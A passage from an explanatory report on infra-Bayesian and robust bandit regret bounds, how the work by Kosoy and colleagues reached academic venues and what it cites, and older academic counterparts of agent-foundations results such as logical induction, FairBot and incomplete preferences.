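This takes 5⁷ × 2 = 156,250 episodes with 5 states and 2 actions, and 40 million with 10 states and 4 actions. After 100 million episodes of the smaller problem, the new bound is about a third of the old one. So the improvement is real but slow to appear. It also has a computational drawback, since Tian and colleagues' algorithm runs efficiently, while Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret here.

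The H√(S³AT) bound also doesn't extend to games like Tian and colleagues', in which both players move at once and the learner can gain by randomising. In a robust decision process, nature responds after seeing each action. Suppose the learner and the opponent each show one side of a coin, and the learner wins 1 if the sides match. With simultaneous moves, the minimax value is 0.5, because the learner can choose at random. If the opponent chooses after seeing the learner's coin, the value is 0, and a bound on regret against 0 guarantees nothing. Appel and Kosoy's general framework can still express simultaneous moves, because it treats a policy and its randomisation together as one option.

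In February 2026, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* still gave T^(2/3) as the worst-case rate for games with unobserved opponents. That November, Liu, Luo and colleagues proved a √T bound in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* and described it as the first for such games. Appel and Kosoy had published a √T bound the year before, but the timing of moves differs in their setting, so their bound doesn't settle the simultaneous case.

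With S again counting the states at each step and rewards on the same scale, Liu and colleagues' bound becomes Õ(H^(3/2)·S·√(AT)). Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient either. Neither theorem includes the other, because Liu and colleagues' bound is smaller than Appel and Kosoy's when there are more states per step than steps per episode, but it assumes that the opponent commits to a policy for each episode, while Appel and Kosoy let nature change its behavior partway through.

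The two game papers also use a stricter benchmark, based only on the policies that the opponent actually used. A learner that meets it will exploit a predictable opponent instead of getting only the minimax value. Appel and Kosoy's agent can also exploit such an opponent if its hypothesis class includes a true hypothesis that is narrow enough.

### Which robust bandits a computer can solve quickly

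All these infra-Bayesian results concern how much data a learner needs, and their algorithms may take impossibly long to run. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of Õ(√T). In this case, the options and the outcomes each form a ball. The reward is a linear function of the option plus a linear function of the outcome, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the option to the average outcome. The solution set of these equations must also not be nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes, because the sine would then be too small.

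The learner combines an option x and an outcome y into one vector (1, x, y). Under the true hypothesis, the average of these vectors for any option lies in a fixed but unknown subspace. The learner represents what it has seen of this subspace with an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid starts tiny, containing no outcome for any option, and grows as the learner adds the kinds of outcome that nature produces, so the learner never has to learn about directions that nature doesn't use. IUCB instead starts with every hypothesis and discards some.

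A simple version of the algorithm plays in blocks of n rounds. For each block, it picks an option for which the ellipsoid contains no outcome, if there is one, and otherwise the option whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best. After the block, it averages the outcomes and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average falls outside. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n enlargements. A block that leads to an enlargement adds at most about n to the regret, and every other block adds about √n. Over T rounds, the total is about n·log n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is around T^(2/3) and gives regret of around T^(2/3).

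This version wastes time by finishing a block even after the outcomes have become clearly surprising. The better version gives each option the score

min_y [ r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y) ]

where p measures how far y departs from what the ellipsoid has recorded. Unfamiliar outcomes now carry a penalty instead of counting as impossible. The learner updates its average after every round and ends the block once the number of rounds so far times p reaches 1, so a large surprise ends it quickly. With λ = √T, the regret falls to about √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T when they gave it their accumulated notes.

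Choosing an option means maximising a minimum, which is often hard. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with a fixed number of quadratic constraints. Bienstock's 2016 algorithm solves such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast general algorithm would also solve a huge range of problems that researchers believe to be intractable:

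- The outcomes form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, instead of a ball.
- The options form a general polytope. (A simplex of options is easy, because the learner can run Exp3 on its corners.)
- The equations depend on the option, the outcome and the hypothesis through products of all three.

In these cases, finding the best option is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding it is easy given the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

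The simplex result is the most limiting, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The medical example has such a list, made up of eight combinations of symptoms. A problem that small may still be quick to solve, but the hardness result makes it unlikely that any method stays efficient as the list grows. The traffic example also falls outside the tractable case, because its reward multiplies the lights' durations by the number of trips.

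### Inherited methods, translations and new theorems

The table lists separately the techniques that the three works borrowed, the older results they restated, and the results they proved for the first time. The new theorems rely heavily on borrowed techniques, which is normal in learning theory. Among the techniques, the market estimator, which uses a pessimistic bettor and widened credal sets, differs most from earlier work on ordinary models.

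| Work | Inherited method | Translation | New theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosoy | Optimism with confidence sets; regret against the minimax value | Stochastic linear bandits and repeated matrix games as robust bandits | √T and ln T bounds for linear credal hypotheses with infinitely many options; lower bounds involving R and the sine |
| Appel and Kosoy | The decision-estimation coefficient; betting markets as forecasters | Robust decision processes as bandits whose options are policies | Bounds from the fuzzy coefficient; Z in place of Z²; H√(S³AT) for robust decision processes |
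| Kosoy and Pathak | Optimism; convex duality; Bienstock's algorithm | Finitely many options as an adversarial bandit | A polynomial-time learner with √T regret; NP-hardness of nearby cases |

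## How did the regret bounds reach academic venues, and who cites whom?

The regret bounds reached academic venues through a master's thesis, which Kosoy posted in May 2024. By July 2025 the work had led to a journal article and a paper at a leading conference on learning theory. By then the titles no longer included "infra-Bayesian", and readers could follow the argument without having seen the forum. Citations of older work have improved, but unevenly. None of the four papers from 2025 and 2026 compared below cites both the economists who derived maximin from axioms and the researchers who developed robust decision processes.

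### From the thesis to the conferences

Kosoy's academic writing on the subject is older than the forum sequence. Appel and Kosoy name Kosoy's 2017 preprint *Forecasting using incomplete models* as one of three inspirations for their betting market. Another is an academic paper, *Defensive forecasting*, which Shafer, Vovk and Takemura presented at a 2005 conference on AI and statistics. The third, like Kosoy's preprint, came from alignment researchers.

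Before the thesis, infra-Bayesianism had few regret bounds. In *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, the forum post that announces the thesis, Kosoy writes that the most interesting one came from Tian and colleagues, academics who did not present it as infra-Bayesian.

Kosoy wrote the thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a learning theorist. In the journal version, Kosoy thanks him for stressing the need for examples. The article has eight numbered examples, including the traffic lights and the patient with three symptoms.

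Kosoy submitted this version to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in November 2024 and revised it in April 2025, and the journal published it that July. It is an abridgement that omits, for example, the proof that every power-law bound must involve R and the sine, which is in the thesis.

Meanwhile, Appel and Kosoy had taken the theory further in a paper for the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), which ran from 30 June to 4 July 2025. The journal article was partly out of date when it appeared, because in it Kosoy lists two open problems that the conference paper had just addressed: the gap between Z² and Z, and the extension from bandits to reinforcement learning. The journal's dates show that the article was revised, but readers can't tell from either publication whether it was first rejected elsewhere.

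Two more papers on the theory followed in 2026. Aryal and colleagues presented their working agent at the Reinforcement Learning Conference's Finding the Frame workshop. In October, Kosoy and Pathak released their preprint on which robust bandits a computer can solve quickly.

That preprint also bears on a guess Kosoy made in a later note on the page of *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*. Kosoy wrote that robust linear bandits lacked an efficient algorithm, probably because nobody had got around to finding one rather than because the problem was very difficult. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm for a special case partly supports this guess. But their hardness result covers outcomes that form a simplex, which the thesis had treated as a natural case, so the guess was too optimistic about the setting as a whole.

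The move into academic venues brought university affiliations, but much of the money still came from organisations concerned with AI safety:

| Paper | Affiliations | Funders and support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kosoy, journal article | Technion; Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience | Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Effective Ventures Foundation USA; Hebrew University scholarship |
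| Appel and Kosoy | Computational Rational Agents Laboratory; Technion | Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Effective Ventures Foundation USA; Advanced Research and Invention Agency; Survival and Flourishing Corporation |
| Aryal and colleagues | 14 universities and colleges; one independent author | Kairos; SPAR |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Technion; Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; Coefficient Giving |

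The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British public body, and the Technion is a university in Haifa. SPAR is a mentoring programme for research on AI safety, which explains the long list of institutions in the third row. One mentor, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago, worked with 14 co-authors. Kosoy's scholarship is the only university funding in the table.

### How "infra-Bayesian" became "robust"

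Kosoy chose "imprecise" over "infra-Bayesian" for the thesis title because the regret bound holds for the worst hypothesis in the class and doesn't average over a prior. According to *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, the result is therefore not "Bayesian" in any non-trivial sense.

The name changed again a year later, when Appel and Kosoy replaced "imprecise" with "robust". Because of the journal's schedule, the two names came out within weeks of each other, both in work by Kosoy on the same kind of bandit. The central object changed names too:

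| What the term refers to | Forum posts | Kosoy, journal article | Appel and Kosoy | Kosoy and Pathak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A closed convex set of distributions | Crisp infradistribution | Credal set | Imprecise belief | Credal set |
| A bandit whose options have such sets | Infra-Bayesian bandit | Imprecise bandit | Robust bandit | Robust bandit |

Of the academic names, "imprecise" suggests the older literature by statisticians and philosophers who followed Levi and Walley, while "robust" suggests that of operations research. A search of titles and abstracts for "infra-Bayesian" alone would find neither paper.

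Some of the theory did not reach academic venues. Kosoy's forum post mentions the open question of whether the bandit results extend to infradistributions with offsets or scale factors, but Kosoy left it out of the thesis because it would have needed too much background to motivate. The journal article and the 2025 conference paper therefore cover only the part of infra-Bayesianism that has the oldest academic counterpart.

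The stated motivation also shifted away from alignment when the work reached academic venues, but a later paper returned to it. On the forum, Kosoy presented the thesis as a test of whether infra-Bayesianism was a viable approach. The introduction to the journal article instead discusses traffic and medicine, and Appel and Kosoy give household robots, self-driving cars and an investment portfolio as possible applications. By October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak were opening their paper with the danger of a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goals. They cite Kosoy's 2018 research agenda, a forum post, as they would any other source, for the claim that alignment depends on better learning without realizability.

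### What the bibliographies contain

The 2020 introduction names none of Gilboa, Schmeidler, Levi and Walley. The later papers compare as follows:

| Paper | Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989 | Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993 | Levi or Walley | Robust decision processes | Forum posts | All references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosoy, journal article, 2025 | No | No | No | No | 0 | 15 |
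| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, five works | 0 | 27 |
| Aryal and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | Both | Yes, two works | 5 | 14 |
| Kosoy and Pathak, 2026 | Yes | No | Both | No | 3 | 81 |

A "No" in this table isn't necessarily a citation gap. The first two papers cite *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities*, a 2014 textbook by Augustin, Coolen, de Cooman and Troffaes that covers the credal sets and lower expectations both papers use. Citing a textbook for standard material is normal academic practice, but it is thin acknowledgement of a whole field, particularly in the conference paper, where the reference appears in a footnote.

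In the 1993 column, Kosoy, Appel and Pathak had no particular reason to cite *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, because their proofs don't use the update rule with offsets. Aryal and colleagues did implement the rule, so theirs is the only paper in the table with a clear gap in that column, although Kosoy had already acknowledged the 1993 source on the forum.

The more surprising omission is in the journal article, which discusses robust Markov decision processes without using that name or citing any of the work on planning. Among the directions for future work, Kosoy describes a Markov decision process whose transitions take values in credal sets instead of single distributions. Such processes had been standard in operations research for twenty years. Kosoy adds that one can already read the results of Tian and colleagues this way, so the passage does lead to a relevant source.

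Appel and Kosoy used that name in a conference paper published at almost the same time. Kosoy had submitted the journal article the previous November, so the passage may have survived from an earlier draft. A reader of one paper would learn about a literature that a reader of the other would miss.

Even the conference paper cites only recent work from that literature. It cites a 2025 overview by Suilen and colleagues and four papers on learning, the oldest from 2013, but not the 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

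Kosoy and Pathak's bibliography is by far the longest of the four and the only one that includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem. They also cite Ellsberg. They don't cite work on robust decision processes, but this omission matters less than it does in the journal article because their bandits have no states.

AI models may have helped a little with the literature search. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT helped them find relevant literature while they worked on the hardness results and the first regret bound. They don't say that it found the economics or philosophy sources, and Kosoy knew of Gilboa and Schmeidler's work well before 2026.

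The same bibliography shows that learning theorists sometimes use credal sets without calling them that. In *smoothed* online learning, an adversary may choose any distribution that isn't too concentrated. For example, if outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1 and the density may be at most 10, an interval of length 0.05 can receive at most half of the probability. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the distributions within such a limit form a credal set, so the smoothed adversary is a special case of theirs. The learning problem differs because the learner in the smoothed setting knows the set in advance and competes with the best hypothesis in hindsight. But the connection gives learning theorists a familiar example to start from when approaching robust bandits.

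### Who uses the work

A simple citation count would poorly measure how far the work has spread, and individual cases are more informative. The thesis and its journal version share most of their title and many of their results, so an index may split citations between them. For example, Appel and Kosoy cite the thesis, while Kosoy and Pathak cite both versions. Some citations are self-citations, and an index of journals and proceedings would miss citations on the forum.

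Aryal and colleagues are the clearest example of new authors taking up the theory, though a programme for AI safety research brought them together. They learned the theory from the forum, and more than a third of their references are forum posts, including the 2020 introduction and two posts by Gelb from 2025. They also cite forum posts for existing work on learnability and regret. They cite neither the journal article nor the 2025 conference paper, although both had been out for months.

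The change of vocabulary may have contributed to this, since Aryal and colleagues kept "infra-Bayesian" in their title. The name suits their agent better than it suited the thesis, because the agent combines ordinary prior probabilities with Knightian uncertainty. But a reader who starts with their paper will find the forum posts first and may not learn that refereed regret bounds exist.

A case from 2026 shows how two groups of learning theorists can work on neighbouring problems with little contact. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) keeps the idea of hypotheses that describe the world only partly, but applies it to predicting labels. COLT published the paper in mid-2026, a year after Kosoy first posted it. In the forum post announcing the paper, Kosoy explains that maximin doesn't suit this purpose because it makes an agent's treatment of the gaps in a model depend heavily on its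 reward function, whereas one might expect gradual learning about the world to depend on it much less.

The learner in this setting may predict several labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose a viewer might choose film A or film B but never film C, and then chooses A. The predictions {A} and {A, B} are both correct. {B} is wrong because it leaves out A, and {A, C} is wrong because it includes C.

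Kosoy proves that for every class of hypotheses, up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best learner can be forced to make over N rounds either stays bounded, grows like √N, or grows like N. The growth rate depends on the Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn online, and on a new "ambiguous" version of it.

In February 2026, eight months after Kosoy's first version, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David posted a paper on a similar problem. As Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, set it up, each case has a set of valid labels and the learner must name one of them. If films A and B are both valid recommendations, B is a right answer even if the learner is later shown only A. They too define new versions of the Littlestone dimension, one for each of three kinds of feedback:

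- The learner sees one valid label. If no hypothesis in the class is exactly right, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, even with only three hypotheses.
- The learner also finds out whether its own answer was valid. Regret then grows no faster than about √T, up to a logarithmic factor.
- The learner sees the whole set of valid labels. Regret stays bounded for a variety of classes.

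The three rates resemble Kosoy's, but Pour and colleagues get theirs by changing the feedback in a setting where every hypothesis may be false. Kosoy's rates differ by class of hypotheses and assume that one hypothesis is true. Neither paper's main theorem restates the other's.

In their discussion of related work, Pour and colleagues compare their approach in detail with two earlier papers on sets of correct labels but do not mention Kosoy. Kosoy and Pathak describe the framework of Pour and colleagues as close in spirit to their own and cite *Ambiguous Online Learning* beside it. The omission occurred even though both groups publish in the same field, work on similar problems and have a colleague in common. Shalev-Shwartz, Kosoy's thesis adviser, wrote a well-known 2009 paper on agnostic online learning with Ben-David and Pál.

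A possible overlap in pure mathematics involves *A domain-theoretic foundation for imprecise probability and credal sets*, which Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian posted in April 2026. Domain theory comes from theoretical computer science and orders partial descriptions by how much information they contain. Credal sets fit this ordering because a smaller set is more informative. For example, an agent knows more if a probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 than if it lies anywhere between 0 and 1. Aryal and colleagues cite the paper for the view that an agent can refine credal sets step by step.

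The Alignment Forum covered the general subject first, in a 2021 post on inframeasures and domain theory. This is weak evidence of a shared result and even weaker evidence of borrowing. Ordering sets by inclusion is an obvious step for anyone who knows domain theory, and inframeasures also have scale factors and offsets, which credal sets lack. Showing that a result was rederived would require matching particular theorems, starting with the case where every scale factor is 1 and every offset is 0.

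## Do other results from agent foundations have earlier academic counterparts?

Four well-known results from outside infra-Bayesianism have older academic counterparts, but their authors treated the earlier work very differently. Research on cooperation between programs, and on agents that learn to predict each other, starts from the academic literature and cites it thoroughly. "Logical Induction" cites more than a hundred works but omits the most closely related ones in forecasting theory. A popular forum post on incomplete preferences rederived ideas that economists had published in 1962 and 2004. The post is also part of a longer dispute about older theorems, which forum writers cited in support of a claim that the theorems don't establish.

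### Logical induction and forecasting

The betting market in Appel and Kosoy's bandit algorithm comes partly from *logical induction*, a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a reasoner who hasn't had time to compute the digit should presumably give a probability of about 10% to its being a 7.

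*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. A slow theorem-prover runs in the background while traders look for mispriced shares. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy generated in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper proves that a computable algorithm can set such prices, and that any such prices have ten further desirable properties. One is calibration, meaning that about 30% of the sentences priced at 30 cents turn out to be true.

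Forecasting theorists had already worked on calibration. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. Rain then follows every low forecast and dry weather follows every high one, so no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated by choosing each forecast partly at random, provided the weather can't depend on the result of that random choice.

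In their 2001 book on game-theoretic probability, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk test forecasts by betting. A sceptic bets at the forecaster's odds, and the forecasts fail if the sceptic can become infinitely rich without risking more than the initial stake. The logical induction criterion is close to this test but limits the sceptic's computing time.

Defensive forecasting, the 2005 method that Appel and Kosoy cite, also anticipates how the market sets its prices. Suppose the sceptic announces in advance how many shares f(p) to buy at each price p, where a negative number means selling, and f has no jumps. If the outcome is y (1 or 0), the sceptic gains f(p)·(y − p). The forecaster can always prevent a gain:

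- If f(p) = 0 at some price, the forecaster chooses that price, and the sceptic doesn't bet.
- If the sceptic buys at every price, the forecaster chooses p = 1, because a share that costs $1 can't make a profit.
- If the sceptic sells at every price, the forecaster chooses p = 0.

The method can fail if f is discontinuous. For example, a sceptic who buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise always bets, and may profit whatever the price.

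Logical inductors face the same difficulty. A logical sentence can state that its own price today is below 50 cents, so, like the contrary weather, it is true exactly when its price is low. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to respond continuously to prices, and the price of such a sentence settles near 50 cents. The same principle applies to many sentences at once, but finding the right prices then takes a fixed-point theorem.

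Garrabrant and colleagues' main addition is their treatment of unproved sentences. In the forecasting game, every bet settles at the end of its round, but a mathematical sentence may remain unproved for centuries or forever. They therefore calculate what a trader's shares would be worth in each world consistent with the proofs found so far.

Suppose the price of an irrefutable sentence φ fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, accumulating an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than $1 in total. Since φ can never be disproved, there would always be a possible world in which each share is worth $1. The trader would count as exploiting the market even if no share ever paid out, so a logical inductor can't let the price fall to zero.

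Traders can also correct prices without knowing which sentences are true. If φ costs 50 cents and its negation costs 30 cents, buying both costs 80 cents and is certain to return $1.

Logical induction extends the scope of the older setting but gives weaker guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues note that its events needn't be mathematical and could be bits in a webcam feed, which would make the task ordinary forecasting. The defensive forecaster stops the sceptic from gaining in any round, while logical inductors have uncomputable convergence bounds and a running time that Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal".

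Garrabrant and colleagues describe their market as an extension of a 2012 learning algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, which also uses bettors, and trace calibration back to Pascal. But they cite neither Foster and Vohra nor Shafer and Vovk, so this is a missing citation. It may also be an independent rederivation, because they say they started from the betting arguments of Ramsey and de Finetti and from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which could lead to the same ideas.

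### Programs that read each other's source code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get only 1 each.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. One such pair consists of two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Both players get 2, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

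Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and offer a sturdier one, FairBot. It cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever. Löb's theorem removes the deadlock. It states that if arithmetic can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the sentence itself. The argument then runs as follows:

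1. Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates".
2. By the definition of FairBot, a proof of A would make the second one cooperate, and a proof of B would make the first one cooperate.
3. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make "A and B" true, and arithmetic can prove this conditional.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates.

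The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, since the proof depends only on what the programs do. If arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no rival can get a payoff of 3 against it. A pair of FairBots is therefore also a program equilibrium.

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get a payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it also finds a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

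| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an added comment | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Barasz and colleagues credit earlier work carefully. They trace the idea of players exchanging programs to Ken Binmore in the 1980s, and CliqueBot to R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) dates McAfee's paper to 1984 and Howard's to 1988. In Barasz and colleagues' account, Tennenholtz "reproduced this result" and added that it was an equilibrium of the larger game. So the repetition occurred within academia, and alignment researchers recorded it. Barasz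 and colleagues also credit the theorem about FairBot to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, and connect their failure to find a best program with impossibility results by the economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning.

FairBot is best described as an extension of Tennenholtz's work, though its theorem doesn't contain CliqueBot's as a special case. It keeps Tennenholtz's notion of equilibrium and adds a way to reach it that still works when a program's code is rewritten. Machine learning research has since returned to the idea. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot and Löb's theorem in an appendix to derive a program equilibrium for the prisoner's dilemma.

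### Agents that must predict their equals

Game theorists posed the grain of truth problem, which arises when each player assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game converge to approximate equilibrium if each plays optimally given its beliefs and assigns positive probability to the others' actual strategies. The theorem doesn't provide a large class of strategies for which every player can meet both conditions.

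*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any beliefs over this class is also in the class, so two such players can predict each other. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) and Foster and H. Peyton Young (2001) proved that no class can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

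Leike and colleagues' solution uses a *reflective oracle*, which *Reflective Oracles* (2015) had proposed as a foundation for game theory. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may itself query the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case it may answer at random.

This freedom avoids a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle says is less likely. If the oracle always answered "1", the program would always output 0, making the answer wrong. Always answering "0" fails in the same way. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program's two outputs are equally likely, so either answer is allowed. Continuity similarly allows the price of a self-referential sentence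 in logical induction to settle near 50 cents.

The class of all programs with access to the oracle then contains its own best responses:

1. A Bayesian mixture of all these programs is also a program with access to the oracle, so the agent's beliefs stay within the class.
2. To choose between two actions worth V₁ and V₂, both between 0 and 1, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, and asks whether this exceeds one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action.
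3. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal.

The agent's strategy is thus also a program with access to the oracle, and other agents of the same kind can assign it positive probability. The oracle's random answers matter because the deterministic optimal strategies typically fall outside the class.

Leike and colleagues combine this with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that Bayesian agents in a known repeated game converge to approximate equilibrium. They also show how convergence can fail when the agents don't know the game. In matching pennies, one agent wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if the sides differ. Suppose the first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, though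 each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But if each strongly believes that any departure from its own pattern will lead to zero reward forever, neither will experiment. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this trap, and they do converge.

This work extends the older theory by supplying a class that satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's assumption. Leike and colleagues cite all the game theorists above and include a small dictionary, in which a "policy" in reinforcement learning is a "strategy" in game theory. Jessica Taylor worked on both this paper and *Logical Induction*, which date from the same year. This paper cites Foster on prediction in games, but *Logical Induction* omits Foster's work on calibration, so thorough citation on one subject doesn't imply thorough citation on another.

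Researchers still disagree about whether the problem is solved. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which also relies on reflective oracles and credits Kalai and Lehrer, presents its result as a solution. Kosoy and Pathak cite work on reflective oracles but still call the problem open, probably because they expect more of a solution. They look for learners that run quickly, whereas no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can only approach the oracle's answers in the limit, with no way to tell when they are close.

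### Preferences with gaps

Standard utility theory assumes completeness, which means that an agent comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Robert Aumann questioned this assumption in 1962. In one of his examples, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if those chances are swapped. This person may be unable to name an exact break-even probability, and Aumann saw nothing irrational in that.

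John Wentworth took up the subject on the forum in 2019. *Why Subagents?* models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that changes its current situation only by unanimous consent. Consider two members who value three options as follows:

| Option | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 2 |
| A−, a worse version of A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

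Both members prefer A to A−, but they disagree about how B compares with either. The committee therefore prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of the others.

A gap differs from indifference because if B had the same utility as both A and A−, then A and A− would have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for A over A−. A single utility function can still be consistent with that preference. The orders A− < B < A, B < A− < A and A− < A < B all rank A above A−, but each also adds a ranking of B that isn't among the original preferences. Wentworth called such a function a "weak utility" and said he knew of no standard term for it. Aumann had already used the same idea for lotteries, with a utility function that must be higher for a preferred option but can also be higher where there is no preference.

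The committee captures the preferences exactly, because one option beats another only if it is better for at least one member and no worse for the other. Wentworth shows that this works for any consistent preferences over finitely many options, and that the smallest such committee has as many members as the *order dimension* of the preferences. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced this measure in 1941.

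Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a counterpart for lotteries in 2004. If an agent's incomplete preferences satisfy independence and a form of continuity, they can be represented by a set of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The committee can compare gambles in this way. An even chance of A or B is worth 2 to the first member and 2.5 to the second, so both prefer it to a sure option worth 1.5 to the first and 2.4 to the second, even though neither A nor B alone is better than that option for both.

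Wentworth ended the 2019 post by calling the case with uncertainty "a wide-open problem", which was only partly true. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had covered the case of known probabilities, and in 1986 Truman Bewley had described an agent with a set of priors that keeps its status quo unless another option is better under all of them. In the Ellsberg urn example, Bewley's agent, unlike a maximin agent, can't rank a bet on red, worth between $40 and $60, against a sure $50, so it keeps whichever it has. But these earlier results start from axioms on preferences, while Wentworth was asking for a theorem that starts from the absence of exploitable behaviour and allows preferences to depend on past choices.

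*Why Subagents?* cites neither Aumann nor Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. Wentworth's remark about terminology is unusually direct evidence that he derived weak utility independently. The committee restates the older idea of representing incomplete preferences by several utilities at once, but using it for preferences that depend on an agent's path goes beyond that idea. By 2024 other forum participants were quoting Aumann's paper in arguments about completeness.

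### The dispute over coherence theorems

Alignment researchers have often argued that an advanced AI system will maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, pointed out that this argument rests on theorems that don't exist. The fault alleged here is nearly the reverse of a citation gap, since the writers named older sources, but for a claim the sources don't contain. EJT went through the usual ones:

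| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness | It doesn't mention exploitation |
| Savage's and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Similar representations in other settings | They don't mention exploitation either |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
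| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It doesn't concern preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

EJT traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which overlooked completeness, and thinks it went uncorrected for more than a decade.

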